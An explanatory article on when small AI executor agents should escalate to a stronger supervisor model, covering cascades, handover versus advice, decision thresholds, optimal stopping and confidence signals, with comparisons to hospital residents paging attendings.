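# When AI agents call on a stronger supervisor: self-triggered and externally triggered escalation

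## Executors, supervisors and the two ways a call for help begins

In a system of AI agents, escalation means passing a decision or a task from a weaker agent to a stronger one. The weaker agent, the executor, carries out the task and is usually a small, cheap language model. The stronger one, the supervisor, is a larger model or a person that the executor can call on. Developers build such pairs mainly to save money, because a strong model costs several times as much to run and most steps of a long task (opening files, running tests, reading the output) don't need one. But the saving is worth little if the call for help doesn't come at the steps that do.

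Suppose the executor is a small coding model fixing a bug that makes the dates on exported invoices come out one day early. It finds the function that formats dates, mistakes an odd line there for the cause, and is about to rewrite the function. The fault is actually in a time-zone conversion that runs when the program saves an invoice, so the edit will make the export look right but leave wrong dates in the database. The small model can call a stronger model, which would probably catch the mistake if given the same files. But no test has failed and no error message has appeared, so the small model will make the call only if it doubts its own diagnosis or if something else makes it call before it edits.

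The gap between the two models can be wide. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) ran a cheap Gemini model alone on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. The model solved 18% of the tasks for $11.48. A stronger Gemini model working alone solved 62% for $45.90. The goal of escalation is to close as much of that 44-point gap as possible for much less than the extra $34.

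### Three arrangements

A developer with a strong and a weak model can use the strong one as an orchestrator, which splits the task and delegates the parts to weaker workers. For the invoice bug, the orchestrator would read the report, diagnose the problem and give the small model the change to make, so the misreading would probably never arise. The drawback is that the strong model takes part in every task, including the many that the small one could have managed alone.

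In a cascade, the weak model attempts the whole query first, and if its attempt fails a check, the whole query goes to the strong model. Every task incurs the cost of the weak model's run, and escalated tasks also incur the cost of the strong model's run. The check can be very crude. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) simulates a cascade that escalates tasks based on a time limit alone, and finds it a strong default for coding agents, with lower cost and no loss of final accuracy. A router is similar to a cascade, but it picks one of the two models before any work starts. Neither would help much with the invoice bug. The bug report looks easy, so a router would probably send it to the weak model. In a cascade, the weak model would make the wrong edit quickly, and that edit may well pass the check.

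In the remaining arrangement, the weak model is the executor and runs the task from beginning to end, while a stronger supervisor helps at particular moments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this in its post *The advisor strategy* (2026) as an inversion of the orchestrator pattern, with the smaller model in charge and the larger one answering when called.

These designs differ mainly in when the choice between models happens. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) uses this difference to sort them into routers, which choose before the work begins, cascades, which choose afterwards, and systems in which the working model itself chooses. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, makes the same division and points out that neither routers nor cascades let the working model notice, halfway through a hard piece of reasoning, that it should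 stop and get help. This gap is serious in long tasks, because much of the evidence that a task is hard appears only once the work is under way.

### Advice and handover

The supervisor can either give advice and let the executor continue, or take over the task. On the invoice bug, advice would be a short reply telling the small model to check how the program stores dates before changing the formatter. In a handover, the stronger model would continue the session and fix the bug itself.

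In Sowietzki and colleagues' system, the advisor sees the task and everything the executor has done so far, but it can't run tools, act on the environment or submit an answer. The executor may follow the recommendation, adapt it or ignore it. Limiting the advisor's role keeps the expensive model's share of the work small, but a good call for help can have no effect if the executor doesn't act on the reply.

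Handover removes that risk but creates another, because the stronger model has to continue from a situation it didn't create, including half-finished edits and wrong turns. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified with one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. When the stronger model inherited the full record of the weaker one's work, it recovered 47% of the quality gap in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. The Claude handover cost an average of $1.61 per task, against $0.72 for using the stronger model from the start. Discarding the weaker Claude model's work at the switch and starting again cost $0.90 and solved more tasks than continuing from it. The GPT handover cost less than using the stronger model alone. Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset points, whether or not the weaker model was in trouble, so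 these figures describe handover in general more than handover at a well-chosen moment.

A handover can be temporary or permanent. In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the large model takes control for a limited number of steps and then gives it back. Its turn is longer if the small model has reported several failures in a row. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) studies permanent handovers, in which the strong model produces every action after the switch.

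### What starts the call

Escalation is self-triggered when it starts because the executor judges that it needs help. It is externally triggered when a rule, a reminder, a monitor or another party starts it, regardless of whether the executor thinks it needs help. Either kind can lead to advice or handover, and systems exist for all four combinations.

| | Advice | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-triggered** | The executor decides when to consult the advisor (Anthropic) | The small model reports that it is making no progress, and the large one takes over for some steps (Gao and colleagues) |
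| **Externally triggered** | A separate controller decides at set points in the workflow (Sowietzki and colleagues) | A score built from signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions, crosses a threshold (Lei and Huang) |

Gao and colleagues and Sowietzki and colleagues disagree about which trigger to trust. Gao and colleagues treat the working model's self-assessment as a natural signal, because the model already reflects on its own progress and using the result requires no extra model or training. Sowietzki and colleagues exclude the executor's self-assessment from their controller because, they argue, language models are bad at locating their own errors and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Their controller considers how far the run has progressed, whether the last output contained an error, and whether the advisor has already given advice.

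The invoice bug is hard for both kinds of trigger to catch. The small model is confident, so it won't call for help on its own. A monitor has no error output to detect, and a time limit won't expire because a confident wrong edit doesn't take long. A rule that the executor must consult the supervisor before its first edit to any file would work. Such a rule is a checkpoint, a fixed point or event at which the executor must call regardless of how difficult the task seems.

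Some escalations combine self-triggering and external triggering. The developer's software can insert a reminder into the conversation that the executor hasn't asked for advice yet, but the executor still chooses whether to ask. A checkpoint written into the executor's prompt leaves it less discretion. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for a product of this kind, includes a rule about first edits with the explanation "This is a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". The executor no longer has to decide whether the task is hard, but it still has to recognise that it has reached the checkpoint and follow the rule, because a prompt can't guarantee compliance. The executor has no part in the decision only when the surrounding software calls the supervisor.

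### Four outcomes, and lateness

Whenever the executor could call the supervisor, it either calls or carries on alone, and either choice can be right or wrong. A call is unnecessary if the supervisor could add too little to justify it. If the executor needs help but carries on alone, that is a missed call. The invoice edit is an example, if the executor goes ahead with it.

Missed calls to the supervisor are harder to detect than unnecessary ones, which show up on the bill. When an executor doesn't escalate, it just takes its next action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to ask. Finding missed calls requires working out what the supervisor would have done.

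Lei and Huang estimate whether a call would help by running both models on each training task from the start. If the weak model fails and the strong one succeeds, a call could have rescued the task. If both succeed, a call would have added only reassurance. If both fail, a call would probably have wasted money, even if the weak model's doubts were justified. That last group can be large. Sowietzki and colleagues count 15 of 50 test tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, that neither of their models ever solved. In the remaining cases, the weak model succeeds and the strong one fails. The method is approximate, as Lei and Huang acknowledge, because a strong model that fails from a fresh start might still have succeeded from the state the weak model had reached.

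A call for help can also come too late. A tally would still count it as needed and made, even though it does less good than an earlier call could have. Sowietzki and colleagues saw both too few calls and late ones when they let the model steering the workflow decide when to bring in the advisor. Across their three benchmarks, the model asked for advice only 0.41 to 0.61 times per task, and 64% to 77% of those requests came in the last third of the run. A controller that had learned from past outcomes made between 7% and 47% of its calls in the last third.

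A call is late when the same call some steps earlier would have achieved more, so a call near the end of a run isn't necessarily late. On the software bugs, the learned controller also made about half of its calls just before the executor submitted its answer, when the advisor could still send the work back for one more revision. For handover, Lei and Huang warn that switching too late may leave little opportunity for recovery, but more than one step may be suitable. They tested switches in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, after an annotating "teacher" had marked points in failed runs where a switch looked useful and the task still recoverable. The strong model often rescued the task when it took over at a marked point, and taking over at a nearby point could also work.

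### Residents and attendings

Hospitals have used a version of this arrangement for much longer than software companies have. A resident is a physician training in a specialty after medical school. An attending is the senior physician responsible for the patient. Residents do much of the work on the wards, day and night, and the attending is often elsewhere. *Page Me if You Need Me*, by Loo, Puri and colleagues, examines how the two communicate when the resident decides whether to page and they don't always agree on what adequate supervision is.

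The resident is the executor and the attending is the supervisor. The attending knows more but has little time and is usually absent, so the resident decides when to call. The attending may then give advice by phone or take a handover by coming in to operate. The case is informative because researchers have asked residents why they hesitate to call, counted the calls they failed to make, and tested whether changing hospital routines changed behaviour.

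The American accreditation rules for residency programmes contain both triggers. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) requires each programme to set guidelines for the circumstances and events in which residents must communicate with the supervising physician, which is an external trigger. The next clause requires each resident to know the limits of his or her authority, and a call made on reaching those limits is self-triggered.

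The same rules distinguish levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior physician is in the room or watches over a live link during the key parts of the encounter. First-year residents must begin this way. Under indirect supervision, the senior physician is elsewhere but immediately available. Under oversight, the senior physician reviews the care afterwards. Indirect supervision corresponds to an executor that can call a supervisor at any time, while oversight is closer to checking finished work. Programmes must choose the level based on the resident's training and ability and the complexity of the patient's condition.

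### Three steps of a self-triggered call

A self-triggered call requires the executor to notice a problem, judge that it merits a call, and make the call. Hospital research has long split escalation into similar stages. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, a review of qualitative studies, describes a sequence in which staff detect that a patient is deteriorating, communicate it and act on it. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* groups recognition and communication together, separate from the treatment that follows, and cites estimates that staff fail to escalate in 10% to 50% of cases. It helps to treat judgement as a separate step for an executor that can choose whether to call.

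In the invoice case, the small model fails at the noticing step. It has no doubts to consider, so it never reaches the later steps.

An executor can misjudge when to call for help even when it has a fair idea of its own abilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy with how readily they escalated, and found the two largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, overestimated its accuracy but still escalated often. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most tasks but tended to go ahead without help. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated when it had no information about its accuracy. Still, it suggests that making a model better at spotting its errors won't by itself make it call for help at the right times.

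The studies of doctors add most on the last step, making the call. A resident can see that the patient is getting worse, believe that the attending ought to know, and still not call. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on trainee doctors, reports that they worry about losing trust, autonomy or reputation, and that they may be reluctant to contact seniors at night. *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* adds that residents have reason to be cautious because the supervisors they would call also evaluate them. *When Should a Surgical Resident Call an Attending Surgeon?* (Silverman, Goldfarb and Baker, 2008) describes surgical residents debating whether to "bother" the attending at all.

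A model's call can also fail at this step because the request times out or the executor has used up its allowance of calls. With Anthropic's tool, the executor then continues without the advice.

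## The decision rule: when a call is worth its cost

An executor pays for a call whether or not the call helps, but it pays for an error only if the error happens. The simplest decision rule compares these two costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state it for an agent that has settled on an answer and must either act on it or escalate to a person. Let c be the cost of a call, L the cost of an error and b the executor's chance of being right. Carrying on alone has an expected cost of (1 − b)L. Calling costs c, if we assume that the supervisor always gets the answer right. The call is cheaper when c < (1 − b)L, which rearranges to

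b < 1 − c/L

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the confidence at which calling and carrying on have the same expected cost. If an error costs as much as four calls, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An executor that is 70% sure faces an expected error cost of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 calls, so it should call the supervisor. If it is 80% sure, the expected error cost falls to 0.8 calls and it should carry on.

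The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs 100 times as much as a call, the threshold rises to 99%, and the executor has to tell a 98% chance of being right from a 99.5% chance. The ratio is similarly high for a resident whose mistake could do lasting harm and whose call would take a few minutes of the attending's sleep. The ratio can also change within a task. In the invoice example, wrong dates in the database are harder to undo than a wrong change to how dates appear on screen. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume the costs are fixed and known, which they list as a limitation.

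The rule depends on the executor's true chance of being right, which the executor can only estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias in either direction raises it more. An executor that overestimates its chances by 10 points behaves as if the threshold were 65% instead of 75%. When its true chance is 68%, it estimates 78% and carries on, at an expected cost of 1.28 calls instead of 1. An executor that underestimates its chances by 10 points behaves as if the threshold were 85%, so it makes some calls that save less than they cost. Neither bias changes the decision when the true chance is far from the threshold.

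Once a constant bias has been measured, moving the threshold by the same amount cancels it, but errors that vary between kinds of case are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of case, which worked better when classifying remote-sensing images.

### From rejection to deferral

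Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived this rule as the best one for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The system answers if it gives either class a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An executor likewise needs only a rough estimate of its confidence, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold.

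In Chow's framework, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and nothing further happens to the rejected item. Later work on "learning to defer" adds a decision maker who receives the item and may also get it wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared the two approaches. At every deferral rate, the model that learned to defer was more accurate than the one that only learned to reject, because it had adapted to the decision maker's strengths and weaknesses.

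Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when deferring is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also show why it can help to account for the expert when training the model. In their toy example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained alone on all the cases, it will probably fit neither group. Training that accounts for the expert lets the model fit the smaller group and defer on the larger one. Developers who combine two commercial language models usually can't train the executor this way, so they can only choose when it calls the supervisor.

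### When the supervisor can be wrong

A fallible supervisor may fail to correct an error, and it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let r be the rescue rate, the share of the executor's failures that the supervisor would get right. Let h be the share of the executor's successes that the supervisor would spoil. If the executor carries on alone, the chance of a right answer is b. If it calls, the chance is b(1 − h) + (1 − b)r, made up of the successes that survive the call and the failures that it rescues. Subtracting b gives the gain from calling, (1 − b)r − bh. The call is worth its cost when this gain, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the call:

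(1 − b)r − bh > c/L

Solving for b gives a threshold of (r − c/L)/(r + h). A perfect supervisor has r = 1 and h = 0, so the threshold reduces to the simple rule.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the left-hand side for cascades. It proves that a system limited to a fixed number of calls maximises expected accuracy by escalating the cases with the largest chance of rescue minus chance of harm. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) states the same rule as escalating when the stronger model's chance of being right exceeds the weaker one's by more than the cost of the call, measured in errors.

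The rule becomes simpler if the supervisor is right with the same probability q on every case, whether or not the executor would have been right. Then r = q and h = 1 − q, and the gain from calling is (1 − b)q − b(1 − q), which equals q − b. The executor should call when

b < q − c/L

If an error counts as much as four calls and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The executor that was 70% sure should now carry on alone. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the rule as the baseline for judging models' choices. In its task, a right answer earns one point, so with an 80% accurate expert, a fee of 0.1 and a waiting charge of 0.1, the executor should call if it is less than 60% sure. If the charges add up to more than the expert's accuracy, the threshold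 is negative and no call is worthwhile.

Real rescue rates can be far below 90%. Wang and colleagues paired a small Qwen model that answered 61.8% of their multiple-choice test questions correctly with a larger one that answered 68.9% correctly. The larger model corrected the small model's wrong answers on 12.4% of all the questions and replaced its right answers with wrong ones on 5.3%. It therefore rescued about 32% of the small model's failures and spoiled about 9% of its successes. If those rates held at every level of confidence, and an error were as bad as four calls, the small model should call only when its chance of being right was below about 18%. Even a blind guess among the four options would be right 25% of the time, so the small model should never call.

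Rescue and harm rates vary from question to question, so a system can gain by choosing which questions to escalate. Wang and colleagues trained one small predictor of rescues and another of harms, using only information from the small model's run. When the system escalated a quarter of the questions, it reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 66.1% using only a predictor of the small model's errors and 63.5% choosing at random. Escalating half of the questions gave 69.4%, slightly better than using the larger model for everything. That difference is about 13 questions out of some 2,580, and other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report rescues in 55% of calls when half of the questions are escalated, which would be more than twice as many rescues as the test set contains. The case for counting harms therefore rests more on the derivation than on this experiment.

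Low confidence can also pick out cases that neither model can solve. On one set of multilingual exam questions, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found that the small and large models both failed on 64% to 67% of the examples. The large model could still correct many of the small model's other errors, but these weren't concentrated among the small model's least confident answers. Escalating the least confident answers first would have used much of the budget on questions that the large model also got wrong.

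Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a plain confidence threshold is optimal if ranking cases by the executor's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap in accuracy between the two models. This holds when the supervisor is equally reliable on every case. The threshold can fail when the supervisor is a specialist, because the executor may escalate cases on which the supervisor is even worse. It can also fail when some of the correct answers are essentially random, because both models are at chance on those cases and calling the supervisor doesn't help. If the cases in use differ from those in training, the executor's confidence may no longer track its accuracy. The supervisor's reliability can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule to allow for this by comparing the model's chance of being right on each case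 with the expert's current chance.

When the supervisor gives advice, r and h have to describe the result after the executor has read the reply. Sowietzki and colleagues point out that an uncertain executor may recover without help and that a confident one may benefit from advice.

### Calling now or waiting for evidence

In a long task, the executor also has to choose when to call. Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision maker watches evidence arrive and chooses when to stop and act. The executor works through a fixed number of steps, and each step produces a signal, such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. The executor uses the signals so far to estimate its chance of finishing with a right answer.

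The executor uses Bayes' rule to update its belief at each step. It multiplies its current odds of success by the likelihood of the new signal in runs that succeed, divided by its likelihood in runs that fail. In Shaikh's simulation, the executor starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Signals lie between 0 and 1, and average one third in runs that will succeed and two thirds in runs that will fail. A signal of one third is four times as likely in a successful run, so it raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the belief to 86%. A signal of two thirds is four times as likely in a failing run, so it lowers the belief to 27%.

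Escalation in this model is a permanent handover to a supervisor with constant reliability q. Let k be the cost of one executor step, T the total number of steps and t the current step. Calling now costs c + (1 − q)L, because the supervisor may also be wrong. Finishing alone costs (T − t)k + (1 − b)L, the remaining steps plus the risk of an error. Calling is cheaper when

b < q − c/L + (T − t)k/L

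Shaikh calls this the myopic threshold. It is the constant-reliability rule plus a term for the steps a handover would save. The simulation sets q at 0.90, the cost of a call at 0.15, the cost of an error at 1, and the cost of each of the 40 steps at 0.002. At the last step, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. At the first step, 39 more steps remain, which add 0.078 and raise the threshold to 0.828. The executor's starting belief is only 0.60, so it calls immediately unless its first signal is very encouraging. In the simulation, it called at the first step on 62% of queries.

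These calls come too early because the myopic rule compares calling now only with never calling. The executor could also take one more step and decide again. A step costs 0.002 and a call costs 75 times as much, so waiting for a little more evidence adds little cost.

Suppose the executor has one step left and a belief of 60%. Calling now costs 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. If the executor takes the last step first, the new signal lifts its belief above 75% in about 45% of cases. It then answers alone and is wrong about 9% of the time. In the other 55% of cases, it calls at a cost of 0.25. The expected total, including the extra step, is about 0.18. This is lower because the executor can skip the call when the signal raises its belief enough, even though its average belief stays at 60%.

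Shaikh uses dynamic programming to extend this reasoning to the whole run. The calculation starts at the last step, where the lowest achievable cost V is the smaller of c + (1 − q)L, for calling, and (1 − b)L, for answering alone. It then works backwards. At each earlier step,

V(t, b) = the smaller of c + (1 − q)L and k + the expected value of V(t + 1, new b)

The second option costs one more step plus the expected cost of acting well from then on. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on the belief, which can change from step to step. With the simulation's numbers, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.08 during the run and then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, so the executor should call early only if it is almost certain to fail. Otherwise it should wait until the last step, when no more evidence can arrive.

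That advice depends heavily on the penalty per step being low. When Shaikh raised the penalty tenfold, to 0.02, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the executor should call immediately. The threshold then fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose again to about 0.30. For a coding agent whose steps include slow test runs, or a resident whose patient is getting worse, the loss from waiting goes beyond computing time, so an early call is easier to justify.

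Earlier medical work used dynamic programming to decide when to defer. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares deferring now with keeping control and possibly deferring later. Bu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *OR for AI That Does OR*, study a case where the evidence is failed attempts. Their system uses language models to write optimisation programs and checks each result with a simulator. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and the system must decide whether to try again, switch to another model or stop. They give conditions under which it is best to try models in order of cost. They also give a schedule for when the share of hard problems is unknown, and its expected loss stays within a constant factor of the loss of a system given the difficulty in advance.

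To compute a schedule like Shaikh's, a developer must know the costs, the supervisor's reliability and how the signals behave. Sowietzki and colleagues avoid this by training a controller on finished runs. Each run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a fixed penalty for every call, and the controller estimates which choice leads to the higher score in each situation. They don't discount later outcomes, because discounting would shrink the value of eventual success relative to the immediate penalty for a call and push the controller towards calling late.

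There is some direct evidence from working agents that timing matters. *LEASH* (2026) tested handovers in agents that operate a computer, on the tasks that its method escalated most often. Compared with handing over at shuffled moments, handing over at the moments the method chose raised the success rate by 4.2 points and cut cost by 15%.

### Shaikh's simulation

Shaikh ran seven policies on 40,000 simulated queries. The running cost below covers the executor's steps and any calls. The last column adds 1 for each wrong answer. Policies marked "Tuned" have a setting that Shaikh adjusted to give them nearly the same running cost.

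| Policy | Accuracy | Running cost | Share escalated | Cost including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% | 0.479 |
| Supervisor alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% | 0.249 |
| Call at the first bad signal (tuned) | 91.0% | 0.114 | not given | 0.204 |
| Finish, then call if confidence is low (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | not given | 0.181 |
| Myopic threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% | 0.195 |
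| Constant threshold on the belief (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | not given | 0.153 |
| Dynamic programme | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% | 0.151 |

The myopic rule escalated far more often than the dynamic programme and still made more errors. Many of its early calls were on queries that the executor would have got right, and the supervisor got a tenth of those wrong. Finishing every answer before deciding whether to escalate gave almost the best accuracy but wasted steps on runs that were clearly failing.

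A constant threshold did nearly as well as the dynamic programme, so a developer who can tune one number on past runs may not need the full calculation. The comparison with calling at the first bad signal is less reliable, because that policy reached 95.6% with a slightly larger budget of 0.118.

The simulation shows that the derived policies behave as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold, and roughly how much each policy loses. It can't show that the assumptions hold for language models. For example, the 96% accuracy exceeds the supervisor's own 90% only because the simulated supervisor is equally reliable on easy and hard queries, so the executor can keep the easy ones and send away the hard ones without lowering the supervisor's accuracy. Shaikh says this margin deserves no weight. In a later test with a constant threshold on two real coding models, the stronger model corrected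 only 56% of the weaker one's failures.

The simulated signals are also unusually informative, since a single one can move the belief from 60% to 86%, and each is independent of the others once the outcome is fixed. Real signals tend to repeat the same information, so an executor that treats them as independent becomes overconfident. When Shaikh added such repetition to a version of the simulation, the cost of the belief-based policy rose from 0.153 to 0.158, still lower than the 0.166 cost of calling at the first bad signal.

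### What a wrong belief costs

Shaikh's main theoretical result limits how much an executor can lose by acting on an inaccurate belief. Write B for the true chance of success given the signals so far, and B̂ for the executor's estimate of it. Regret is the expected extra cost of deciding on B̂ instead of B. For a choice between calling now and finishing alone, at the myopic threshold,

Regret ≤ L × E|B − B̂|

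where E|B − B̂| is the average size of the gap between the two. The proof is short. The executor loses something only if B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold, since otherwise it makes the right choice anyway. When they do, the loss is L times the distance from B to the threshold. The threshold lies between B and B̂, so that distance can't be larger than the gap.

At the last step of the simulation, for example, the threshold is 0.75. If the true chance is 0.70 and the executor believes it is 0.80, it answers alone at an expected cost of 0.30, when calling would have cost 0.25. The extra 0.05 is within the limit of 0.10.

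The short form of the bound fails at thresholds where the two options don't cost the same. For example, if the threshold is badly chosen at 0.50, the true chance is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, the executor carries on and loses 0.26, even though its estimate is off by only 0.02. In general the bound needs a second term, which is the difference in cost between the options at the threshold multiplied by the probability that B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

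Nobody can observe B directly, so Shaikh links the bound to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Regret is at most L times the square root of the difference between the Brier scores of B̂ and B. A developer can therefore lower the bound by training the executor to give estimates with a lower Brier score.

Calibration alone does not prevent unnecessary calls. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) explains that calibration is appealing because it lets a decision maker treat predictions as true probabilities in any task. But in Shaikh's simulation, an executor that reports a 60% chance of success on every query is perfectly calibrated, because it succeeds 60% of the time. Its reported probability is always below the calling threshold of 0.75, so it always calls, at a cost of about 0.25 per query, compared with 0.151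 for the dynamic programme. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and this failure to distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

Shaikh concludes that improving the executor's beliefs matters more than improving the decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this. With accurate beliefs, using the myopic rule instead of the dynamic programme added 0.044 to the cost per query. Estimating the beliefs from only 25 labelled runs added less than 0.0016.

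Confident errors did much more damage. In a further test, Shaikh gave some of the failing queries signals typical of successful ones. As the share of failing queries disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The executor also went from calling on 47% of queries to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe.

Better calibration would not have caught these failures, although Shaikh presents this as the bound's worst case, in which the executor's belief is high and the true chance is low. Out of every 100 queries, 60 are successes and 12 are disguised failures, and the executor can't distinguish them using its signals. A perfectly calibrated executor would give all 72 the same chance of success, 60/72 or 83%. That is above the final threshold of 0.75, so it would still be right not to call, and the 12 failures would go through. The executor has no regret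 over them, as the bound defines it, because it made the best choice its signals allowed. Catching these failures takes information from another source, and Shaikh suggests a lightweight check of whether another model agrees with the answer.

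## How an executor can tell that it is failing

The decision rule needs an estimate of the executor's chance of success, which the executor must base on something it can measure while it works. Researchers have tried the probabilities the model gives to its next words, the agreement between several of its answers, its internal activations, the confidence it states when asked, and its reports on whether it is making progress.

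A good signal is calibrated and also gives failing runs lower scores than successful ones. A developer can often fix poor calibration by using past runs to rescale the scores, but no rescaling helps if failing and successful runs get the same scores. For this reason, most studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

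### Token entropy and the top-two margin

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and an even split between the two gives 1 bit. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which is 80 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. If a model gives one token 50% and spreads the rest over hundreds of others, the wide margin suggests confidence while the high entropy suggests uncertainty.

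Both measures need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. But Shaikh points out that many commercial services provide these probabilities only after the model has finished writing, or not at all.

The larger problem is that uncertainty about the next token is different from uncertainty about the task. A model choosing between two equally good variable names has high entropy, even though either name would work. On the invoice bug, the small model could write its mistaken edit with low entropy, because the edit is ordinary code that follows from the wrong diagnosis.

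### Shaikh's test on two coding models

Shaikh tested whether these signals could trigger real escalations. The executor was Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an open coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the supervisor was the 7B version of the same model. They worked on 257 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with tests that check the answers. Alone, the executor solved 62.3% of the tasks and the supervisor solved 80.9%.

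At every token, Shaikh recorded the entropy, the token's log-probability and the margin between the two most likely tokens. A logistic regression then estimated the chance of success from the running averages of these signals. The regression used for each task was fitted on other tasks. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.758, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about three times in four.

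From about 5% of the way through an answer, average entropy was higher in the answers that would fail. Between 25% and 55%, that gap nearly disappeared and briefly reversed. Some failing answers had low entropy at this stage because they were confidently wrong, while some successful answers had high entropy because they were covering hard material. An executor that looked only at its latest tokens would have learned almost nothing during this stretch, and would briefly have drawn the wrong conclusion.

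The running averages did not lose predictive power because they retain earlier evidence. Suppose entropy averages 0.6 in the first quarter of a failing answer and 0.4 in the first quarter of a successful one, then 0.5 in the second quarter of both. At the halfway point, the latest tokens no longer separate the two answers, but the running averages are still 0.55 and 0.45. In the experiment, the AUROC of the accumulated estimate rose from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end, levelling off in the middle without falling.

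Shaikh's policy abandoned the executor's answer and called the supervisor as soon as the estimate fell below 50%. It escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and reached 74.7% accuracy. The two models used 0.98 times as many tokens as the executor would have used alone, because abandoning answers early saved about as many tokens as the supervisor added. Letting the executor finish every answer before escalating the least confident ones took 1.41 times as many tokens to reach 75% accuracy. Calling early therefore used 30% fewer tokens, even though the early estimate was weaker than the one available at the end.

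Those figures count a token from the 7B model as costing the same as one from the 1.5B model. If the supervisor's tokens cost five times as much and made up a quarter of all tokens, the executor and supervisor together would cost about twice as much as the executor alone.

The supervisor solved 54 of the executor's 97 failures, a rescue rate of about 56%. It solved 208 tasks in all, so it must have solved 154 of the executor's 160 successes and failed the other 6, a harm rate of about 4%. If avoiding one error is worth four calls, the executor should escalate when its confidence is below (0.56 − 0.25)/(0.56 + 0.04), or about 52%. This assumes that both rates are the same at every level of confidence. The executor needs the confidence signal to choose which tasks to escalate, because calling the supervisor on all 257 would gain only 48 right answers, or 0.19 per call, which is less than the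 0.25 needed to justify a call. No choice of tasks could have raised accuracy above 83.3%, because both models failed on 43 tasks.

The evidence is narrow. Shaikh tested one pair of small, older models on one benchmark with one random seed, and used a constant threshold instead of the changing schedule that the theory recommends. The token counts imply that the executor's answers averaged about 60 tokens, so a call 29% of the way through an answer of that length would come after fewer than 20 tokens. An agent fixing a real bug reads files, runs tests and changes its plan over dozens of steps, so it has more evidence about whether it is failing but can also misread that evidence in more ways.

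### Repeated samples and internal activations

The model can also answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. If eight answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit. Because answers are grouped by meaning, differences in wording don't raise the entropy as they do with token entropy. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, since eight identical wrong answers also have zero entropy.

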